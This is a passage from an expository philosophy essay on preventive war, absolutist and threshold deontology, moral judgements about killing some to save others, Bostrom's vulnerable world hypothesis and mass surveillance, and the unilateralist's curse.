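| Soldiers liable, 20 averted per civilian | 20% |
| Soldiers not liable, 5 averted per person killed | 15% |
| Soldiers not liable, 20 averted per person | 60% |

These figures still multiply harm by probability, so the problems of averaging still apply. But they show that most of the disagreement is about liability. Soldiers training for an invasion their government has already ordered may be liable. Conscripts whose government might one day decide to invade are much more like the stranger reaching into his coat. If the conscripts are not liable, the strike is itself an unjust attack, and they are permitted to fight back.

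Like the town with its sea wall, the state also has to consider waiting until it knows more. Suppose the chance of attack is 10%, and that in four years the state will know whether the attack is coming. Striking then would kill 20,000 people, while striking now would kill 15,000. If the late strike were sure to work, waiting would lead to 2,000 expected deaths, far fewer than the 15,000 from striking now. But if the late strike had more than a 26% chance of failing, striking now would have the lower expected harm. So the argument for preventive war depends more on whether the state will have a later chance to stop the attack than on how terrible the attack would be.

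A strike may also provoke harm by others. McMahan imagines an aggressor who threatens to destroy an ally's capital with a nuclear weapon if its victim keeps fighting. He thinks the victim must count those deaths but give them less weight, because the aggressor would cause them. A state planning a preventive war must weigh the harm from retaliation in the same way. It must also consider how its neighbours might respond to its policy. If they know it will attack whenever it thinks a future threat is large enough, they have more reason to expect an attack and may, by the same reasoning, strike first.

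## Whether any response is too extreme for a large enough threat

McMahan relaxes his limits on killing innocent people as the stakes rise, and he permits killing five as a means of saving 10,000. A government that feared losing a whole country could extend this reasoning to conclude that it may do anything. That conclusion is false if some acts are wrong no matter what they would prevent.

### Three answers

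Consequentialists judge an act only by its results, so they rule out no kind of act in principle. Rawling, in *Deontology*, points out that on this view you may have to kill an innocent person yourself if nothing else will stop other people from killing many more. Consequentialists can still support strict rules. They may want a total ban on torture, for example, because officials who are allowed to torture in emergencies will treat too many situations as emergencies. But if breaking the rule would clearly do more good, counting all the effects, they have no reason to keep it.

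That is hard to accept when a surgeon could save five patients by killing a healthy person for his organs. *Trolley Problems Reimagined*, by Nelkin, McKenzie and colleagues, lists this among the cases in which most people think it wrong to save the five. A consequentialist could forbid the operation by counting a killing as much worse than a death from disease. However, Nelkin and colleagues note that this doesn't help when the danger comes from murderers. Killing one person to prevent two murders reduces the number of killings, so the revised theory still permits it.

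Absolutists hold that some acts are always wrong. Elizabeth Anscombe thought this about knowingly punishing someone for a crime he did not commit, and Immanuel Kant about breaking a promise. McNaughton and Rawling (2011), in *Deontological ethics*, give the example of the traditional Catholic rule against ever intentionally killing an innocent person. Absolutists can agree that the destruction of a city would be terrible, but they think a person who refuses to commit murder to prevent it is not responsible for it in the way a murderer is responsible for a death.

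Absolutism is one form of deontology, a family of moral theories that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) contrasts with consequentialism. *Threshold deontology* is a more moderate form. Its supporters agree that it is wrong to kill one innocent person to save two, but they would permit the killing if it were the only way to save a large city. They hold that somewhere between these cases is a threshold at which the stakes override the victim's right.

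### Supreme emergencies and rights without exceptions

The political philosopher Michael Walzer gave the best-known example of a threshold in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). He thought that armies must never deliberately attack civilians except in a "supreme emergency", when the danger is imminent and of an extraordinary kind. Britain faced one after the fall of France in 1940. A Nazi victory seemed close and would have been an immeasurable evil. Bombers were Britain's only means of striking Germany, and they were too inaccurate to hit anything much smaller than a city. Walzer was prepared to accept the bombing of German cities at that time, although nobody knew whether it would work.

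He thought the exception lapsed once the Soviet Union and the United States had entered the war, because Britain was then no longer likely to lose. Most of the German civilians killed in the raids died after that. A response that was justified at first can continue after the emergency ends, as the bombing did, since by then Britain had built the bombers and trained the crews.

International law treats some rights as absolute. Under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights of 1966, a state may suspend certain rights during an emergency that threatens the life of the nation, but only as far as the situation strictly requires. No state may ever suspend the rights against arbitrary killing, torture and slavery, or freedom of thought and religion, among others. Under the UN's 1984 convention against torture, not even war can justify torture.

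The European Court of Human Rights applied a similar rule to a German case. In 2002 police officers threatened a kidnapper with severe pain to make him reveal where he was holding an 11-year-old boy, not knowing that the boy was already dead. The court ruled that the officers had violated the ban on inhuman treatment, even though they were trying to save the boy's life.

Lawmakers don't have to be moral absolutists to support a legal ban without exceptions. They may believe that torture could be justified in some imaginable case and still refuse to write an exception because they expect governments to abuse it. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights also has only a short list of rights that states may never suspend. In an emergency, states may suspend the rights to privacy, free movement and peaceful assembly, which leaves room for very intrusive measures.

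### When an act only might violate a right

Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, argues that absolutism breaks down because people are hardly ever certain what their acts will turn out to be. Suppose that it is always wrong to knowingly punish an innocent person. Jurors can never be completely sure that a defendant is guilty, so an absolutist has to decide how much doubt the rule allows. Huemer considers three possibilities:

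- **No doubt at all.** Courts could then never convict anyone.
- **Any doubt short of certainty.** The rule would then forbid punishment only when the jury was certain that the defendant was innocent, so it would almost never apply.
- **Doubt up to a limit, such as a 5% chance of innocence.** This sounds sensible, but it leads to contradictory verdicts about combinations of acts.

Suppose two defendants each have an independent 3% chance of being innocent. The jury may convict either one, whatever it decides about the other. But the chance that at least one is innocent is 1 − 0.97², or about 5.9%, so convicting both exceeds the limit. A ceiling on catastrophic risk caused the same problem for the regulator with two pesticides.

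An absolutist could apply the limit on the chance of punishing an innocent person to a whole series of convictions. But the rule would then forbid the whole system even if courts convicted only when the chance of innocence was 0.005%, a thousandth of the limit, because they would still punish about 50 innocent people in a million convictions. If the limit applied to each jury's convictions separately, the standard of proof for a defendant would, oddly, depend on which trials the jurors had sat on before.

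Another reply, defended by Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch in 2008, is an individualist view that limits the risk to each person. Courts could then convict many people, as long as no one faced too high a risk of undeserved punishment. Huemer tests the idea with a soldier who can end a just war in three ways, each of which would save far more lives than it took. He could shoot the enemy leader's brother, who might be a non-combatant. He could bomb a building whose 500 occupants are either all combatants or all non-combatants. Or he could let a computer choose one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million non-combatants.

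| Tactic | Greatest risk to any one innocent person | Expected innocent deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Shoot the brother | 10.1% | 0.1 |
| Bomb the building | 10% | 50 |
| Destroy a random city | 10% | 1,000,000 |

If the limit is 10%, the rule forbids only the first tactic, which is clearly the least bad. A defender could add a limit on the total number of victims, but that would bring back the problem with combinations.

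Some absolutists forbid only *intentional* harm to the innocent, and hope to avoid the problem because people usually know their own intentions. A pilot who bombs an arms factory knows he isn't trying to kill civilians, even if he can't know whether any are inside. This helps with side effects, but not when a pilot intends to kill a particular man and isn't sure whether the man is innocent, so the absolutist still has to decide how much doubt to allow.

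In *Action, Deontology, and Risk* (2017), Sergio Tenenbaum rejects the assumption that deontologists should treat an act that risks harm as a weaker version of an act certain to cause it. He describes a driver who could deliver food to a famine-stricken town in time only by crossing farmland where children often play and where he could not see them from his truck. Crossing is wrong during the school holidays, when many children are about, but it may be his duty during the harvest, when a strictly enforced rule keeps them away.

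Tenenbaum thinks multiplying the wrongness of killing a child by its probability makes sense for people who want to produce as much of some value as possible, as investors do. But deontological rules apply to what people intentionally do, and he argues that risk changes what they are intentionally doing. An absolutist could similarly say that a jury that mistakenly convicts an innocent man on overwhelming evidence does something different from a jury that knowingly condemns one.

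This is a good reply to the claim that every theory must multiply. It also explains why a fair court system that makes mistakes is not guilty of a million small injustices. But Tenenbaum accepts that likelihood can determine whether an act is permissible. So someone still has to judge when crossing a field becomes reckless, and the combinations that trouble Huemer could arise near that boundary.

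Huemer would drop absolutism and give every reason a finite weight. If killing an innocent person is as bad as losing 1,000 lives, a 1% chance of killing one is as bad as losing 10 lives. Two small risks then add up without contradiction, as they do on the expected-harm view. Rights can still be very weighty, so his account is a kind of threshold deontology.

### Where the threshold lies

Critics call any particular threshold arbitrary. If killing an innocent person is wrong when it saves 999 people but permissible when it saves 1,000, one more life seems to determine whether the killing is permissible, although that life is worth no more than any other. The philosopher Tyler Cook, who argues that threshold deontology really is a form of deontology, names Larry Alexander and Anthony Ellis among its critics.

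In *Deontology at the Threshold* (2000), Alexander pointed out strange consequences of threshold deontology. Suppose 999 people are in danger, one short of the number that would justify killing an innocent person to save them. A rescuer could lead one more person into the same danger and then kill an innocent man to save all 1,000. The theory seems to allow this, although the extra person was safe before.

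A supporter can deal with this example by refusing to count anyone whom the rescuer endangered in order to reach the threshold. The general charge of arbitrariness needs a different answer, and there are several:

- **The threshold is vague.** No exact number of hairs separates bald men from others, yet some men are clearly bald. Likewise, two lives may clearly be too few and a million clearly enough, with no sharp line between them.
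- **Nothing has to jump at the threshold.** If the right not to be killed has the weight of 1,000 lives, killing one person to save 1,001 is only slightly better than refusing, and killing one to save 999 is only slightly worse.
- **Other theories need such numbers too.** Anyone who weighs lives against money or freedom has to choose an exchange rate, and people can reasonably disagree about it.

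The appeal to weights works best because it explains why one more person can matter near the threshold without being special. But it makes the theory start to look like consequentialism with a heavy penalty for killing. The two still differ if the penalty applies to what each person does herself. Someone may then refuse to commit one murder to prevent two, which a consequentialist who wants as few murders as possible can't do.

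None of these answers specifies the number. Supporters usually have catastrophes in mind and set it very high, but the theory doesn't require that. Someone could instead look for it in the moral judgements most people share, which psychologists have begun to measure.

### Experiments on killing some to save others

Ryazanov, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond killing one to save five*, analysed the answers of almost 1,600 people in five online experiments. Most earlier research had asked about killing one person to save five. They varied the numbers and the probabilities instead, and used what they called the expected ratio:

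$$\frac{\text{number saved} \times \text{chance of saving them}}{\text{number killed} \times \text{chance of killing them}}$$

In the first experiment, 110 people each read about one plan that would save others from a terrorist attack but harm bystanders. They rated it from −5 (very confident that the character in the story should not carry it out) to 5 (very confident that he should).

| Plan | Expected ratio | Average rating | In favour |
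|---|---|---|---|
| Kill 99 to save 100 | 1.01 | −2.2 | 27% |
| Kill 1 to save 2 | 2 | 0.1 | 48% |
| Kill 1 to save 100 | 100 | 2.2 | 80% |
| Take a 2% chance of killing 1 to save 2 | 100 | 2.0 | 82% |

Killing 99 people to save 100 was much less popular than killing 1 to save 2, although the net benefit is the same. To test whether the ratio of deaths to lives saved mattered, rather than the net benefit, Ryazanov and colleagues asked 135 other people about killing 1 to save 2, 10 to save 20 or 100 to save 200. The average ratings were almost the same. They found the same pattern among 129 people who read a more detailed story, in which a rocket would destroy a stray missile but kill people in a field below.

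Another 616 people read versions of the missile story in which the rocket might not kill anyone. At a given ratio, support did not clearly differ between a rocket that was certain to kill one person and a rocket with a 1% chance of killing 100. Support was 72% at a ratio of 1.25, 74% at a ratio of 2 and 88% at a ratio of 5.

In the last experiment, with 603 people, the *rescue* was uncertain. The rocket would certainly kill someone, but the missile might have missed its target anyway. This time the probability made a large difference. When the missile was certain to hit, 84% favoured firing the rocket, compared with 40% when it had only a 1% chance of hitting a much larger group, although the expected ratios were the same. Many participants therefore departed from expected harm when a response had certain victims and would probably prove unnecessary, which is the kind of case that matters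 most for remote catastrophes.

Ryazanov and colleagues conclude that people's judgements fit threshold deontology. Their first experiment suggests that many people are neither absolutists nor consequentialists. In it, 80% of one group accepted killing one person to save 100, but only 27% of another group accepted killing 99 to save 100. If the groups were otherwise alike, at least 53% of people would accept the first plan but reject the second. But each person saw only one plan, so the experiment didn't measure anyone's own threshold, and the groups had fewer than 30 members on average. Ryazanov and colleagues also acknowledge that their data don't prove that such a principle caused the answers.

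The findings have a limited bearing on ethics. As Ryazanov and colleagues say, an act is not permissible just because most people think so. They treat judgements about cases as evidence to weigh against the appeal of general principles, and to revise when the two conflict. On this approach, the results count against philosophers who claim that common opinion supports absolutism or consequentialism. The results also raise the question of whether thresholds should depend on ratios. Nelkin and colleagues think there is a reason they should, because killing 100 people to save 200 looks like 100 separate exchanges of one life for two.

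The results provide little evidence of how people would judge responses to a threat of extinction, because no story put more than 500 people in danger. A person who would kill one to save 100 might still refuse to kill 80 million to save 8 billion, although the ratio is the same.

### From extinction risk to constant surveillance

Governments could respond to a threat to humanity by restricting everyone's freedom without killing anyone. Michael Huemer, a critic of intrusive government, describes an argument for this in his blog post *The Case for Tyranny* (2020) and finds it hard to answer. If humanity lasts another million years, with 8 billion people alive at a time and each living 80 years, there will be 100 trillion future lives. A decision with a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction therefore has an expected loss of 100 million lives.

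Huemer adds that technology is becoming more powerful and cheaper, and that people can nearly always misuse it. A device that lets anyone design a cute kitten, or an AI system that finds ways to save lives, might also let anyone design a virus as contagious as COVID-19 and as deadly as AIDS. If these trends continue, a single person will eventually be able to destroy everyone, and at least one of the world's 8 billion people will want to do it.

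Huemer doubts that milder measures will be enough. Governments can restrict the most dangerous technologies, but they may not recognise all of them in time. They can build defences, but attacking is usually cheaper. During the Cold War, for example, the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told the Soviet Union that if it built a missile shield, the United States would build more missiles. That leaves constant monitoring of everyone, including officials, and Huemer ends by asking his readers for a better idea.

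Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* sets out a more detailed version, the one that Cremer and Kemp attack. He compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) and some grey (mixed), but one might be black, a technology that destroys the civilisation that invents it. He imagines that physicists in the 1930s had found a way to set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. Secrecy would have failed sooner or later, and nobody could have removed all the world's glass and metal.

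Nick Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its present "semi-anarchic" condition. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in global output lasting over ten years. He calls the world semi-anarchic because governments can't reliably stop individuals from committing serious crimes, states can't reliably cooperate when vital interests are at stake, and people's motives vary widely.

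Varied motives matter because a few people would use such a weapon whatever the consequences for themselves. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would, which means over 8,000 people worldwide. If each could destroy a city and police stopped 99.9% of them, about eight cities would still be destroyed.

To show what adequate policing might require, Bostrom imagines that everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. AI would analyse the recordings and alert officers to anything suspicious. At $140 per person a year, the system would cost less than 1% of the world's output. Governments without such a system might imprison anyone more than about 1% likely to try to destroy a city. Bostrom expects that after a few cities had been destroyed, the public would accept locking up 100 innocent people for every real plotter.

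If an attack would kill a million people, each detention at that 1% level would save 10,000 lives on average. Consequentialists and many threshold deontologists would accept detention on those terms, but an absolutist who thinks it is always wrong to imprison the innocent would not. So for most people the main question is whether the story's assumptions hold in the real world, and in particular whether detention or surveillance would prevent the attacks.

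### Tyranny as a catastrophe

One of Huemer's readers objected that small groups have ruined whole peoples most effectively through governments, so a powerful state is itself a threat to humanity's survival. Huemer agreed, but answered that individuals are still dangerous and that people need a solution to both threats. The reader replied that there may be no good solution, and that a strong state may be worse than nothing. The reader's reply is stronger, because needing a solution doesn't show that a strong state would work.

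Bostrom acknowledges that surveillance could help a despot prevent rebellion, or let an intolerant majority control every part of life. If a bad ideology took hold in a world government, there might be no other country left to show that a better way was possible. Even a system that officials kept switched off would create a risk of what he calls "turnkey totalitarianism". He suggests that use of the system might require several independent bodies to agree, and that building one carefully in calm times might prevent a worse one from being built in a crisis. He offers no overall judgement on whether the world should build such a system.

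Suppose that surveillance would lower the chance of extinction by *a* and raise the chance of a permanent world tyranny by *b*. Write *V* for the value of humanity's future and *k* for the share of it that the tyranny would destroy. Leaving other effects aside, surveillance reduces expected harm only if

$$aV > bkV, \quad \text{that is, if} \quad a > bk$$

If surveillance lowered the chance of extinction by 1 percentage point but raised the chance of permanent tyranny by 3 points (*b*), and tyranny would destroy half of the future's value (*k*), then *bk* would be 1.5 points. That is more than the 1-point reduction in extinction risk, so surveillance would do more harm than good. This would be true whether the future held 10 billion lives or 10¹⁵, because the size of the future cancels out. For people who think tyranny would be worse than extinction because of the misery it would cause, *k*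 is above 1.

Simon Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, gives suffering still more weight. He argues that measures against extinction should generally not raise the risk of severe suffering on a large scale. He thinks it especially wrong to expose people to great harm, without their consent, for a "pure" benefit to others, one that doesn't relieve anything bad. A driver may put pedestrians at slightly greater risk to rush an injured person to hospital, but not to give someone a more intense pleasure. Knutsson counts the creation of happy future people as a pure benefit at most, so the 100 trillion lives in Huemer's calculation would not justify risking a tyranny. His view would allow measures that prevent wars, because they reduce the risks of both extinction and severe suffering. People who regard lost future lives as a grave harm will reject his argument.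 Even on Knutsson's view, surveillance might be justified to protect people now alive, because protecting them is not a pure benefit.

It is also uncertain whether the world is vulnerable in the way Bostrom describes. He calls that an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it isn't. In his reply, *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, Hanson (2018) doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable and warns against relying too much on governance. Huemer's figure of 100 trillion lives also depends on the assumption that humanity will be safe for a million years if it survives the present danger. Thorstad's point about continuing danger applies here too, since a 1% risk of extinction in every later century would make the stakes about a hundred times smaller.

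### Why high stakes are not enough

An extreme act needs more than a large threat to justify it, even for someone who rejects absolutism. Suppose that the act would certainly kill 1,000 innocent people, and that killing is permissible only if it saves at least 1,000 expected lives for each person killed. The act must save at least a million expected lives. If the threat is a 1% chance that all 8 billion people will die, its expected harm is 80 million deaths, so the act must remove at least an eightieth of the danger. Fear of the threat is not evidence that the act would do this.

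A milder measure may do almost as well. Suppose a measure that harms nobody would lower the chance of extinction from 1% to 0.01%. The remaining expected harm would be 800,000 deaths, so adding the extreme act couldn't save the required million even if it were certain to work. Bostrom lists several milder measures against engineered diseases, including background checks on laboratory staff, closer tracking of dangerous materials, and having a few supervised companies make DNA to order so that nobody needs their own machine. He warns that these protect against only some dangers, but a government that hasn't tried them has little basis for claiming that only constant surveillance will work.

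The act must also not add more risk than it removes. If it lowered the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points but had a 0.2% chance of starting a war that killed everyone, it would increase expected deaths by 8 million, in addition to the 1,000 people it killed directly.

Astronomical stakes weaken the first two of these tests. If 10¹⁵ future lives count, the act needs to lower the chance of extinction by only one in a billion, and numbers this large soon exceed any finite threshold. An absolutist would still refuse, and so would anyone who accepts Ord's limit on sacrifices or shares Shulman and Thornley's doubts about what a democracy could sustain. There is also a practical reason to refuse, because nobody can predict the effects of a massacre or a coup to within one part in a billion, so nobody could know whether such an act made extinction more or less likely.

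### Twenty groups deciding separately

The people who judge that a threat justifies a drastic act may be the ones who are mistaken. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a hypothetical case in which any of 20 countries could cool the Earth by releasing particles into the atmosphere. Nineteen decide against it, but one thinks the benefits outweigh the risks and goes ahead, so the most optimistic country decides for all of them.

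The chance that at least one group acts by mistake grows with the number of groups, just as a yearly risk of ruin adds up over time. If each of 20 groups has an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging the act justified, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. This holds even if every group is careful and wants only the common good. For the overall chance to be 5%, each group's chance of error would have to be about 0.26%.

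A group can correct for this by treating the others' restraint as evidence that the act is not justified. Suppose it starts with even odds that the act is justified, and each group would recognise a justified act only 30% of the time. If it then finds that it is the only one of the 20 in favour, the odds are about 55 to 1 against the act being justified.

Bostrom and colleagues propose that groups should share their evidence, adjust their estimates or defer to a collective decision such as a majority vote. If each of the 20 groups has an independent 5% chance of error, the chance that 11 or more make the same mistake is less than one in a billion. Voting gives much less protection if the groups all rely on the same faulty report. Requiring unanimity would make it too easy to block a necessary measure. If each group had a 5% chance of wrongly opposing the measure, there would be a 64% chance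 that at least one blocked it.

Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support deferring to others. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how hopeless the American war in Vietnam was, although most colleagues with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses this concession to defend people who act alone. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that scholars in the past may have been too obedient for other reasons. Ellsberg's colleagues may also have kept quiet because they feared prison, so their silence would be weak evidence that the leak was wrong. Fear of punishment is a less plausible explanation when 19 governments have each studied a plan to cool the Earth and rejected it.
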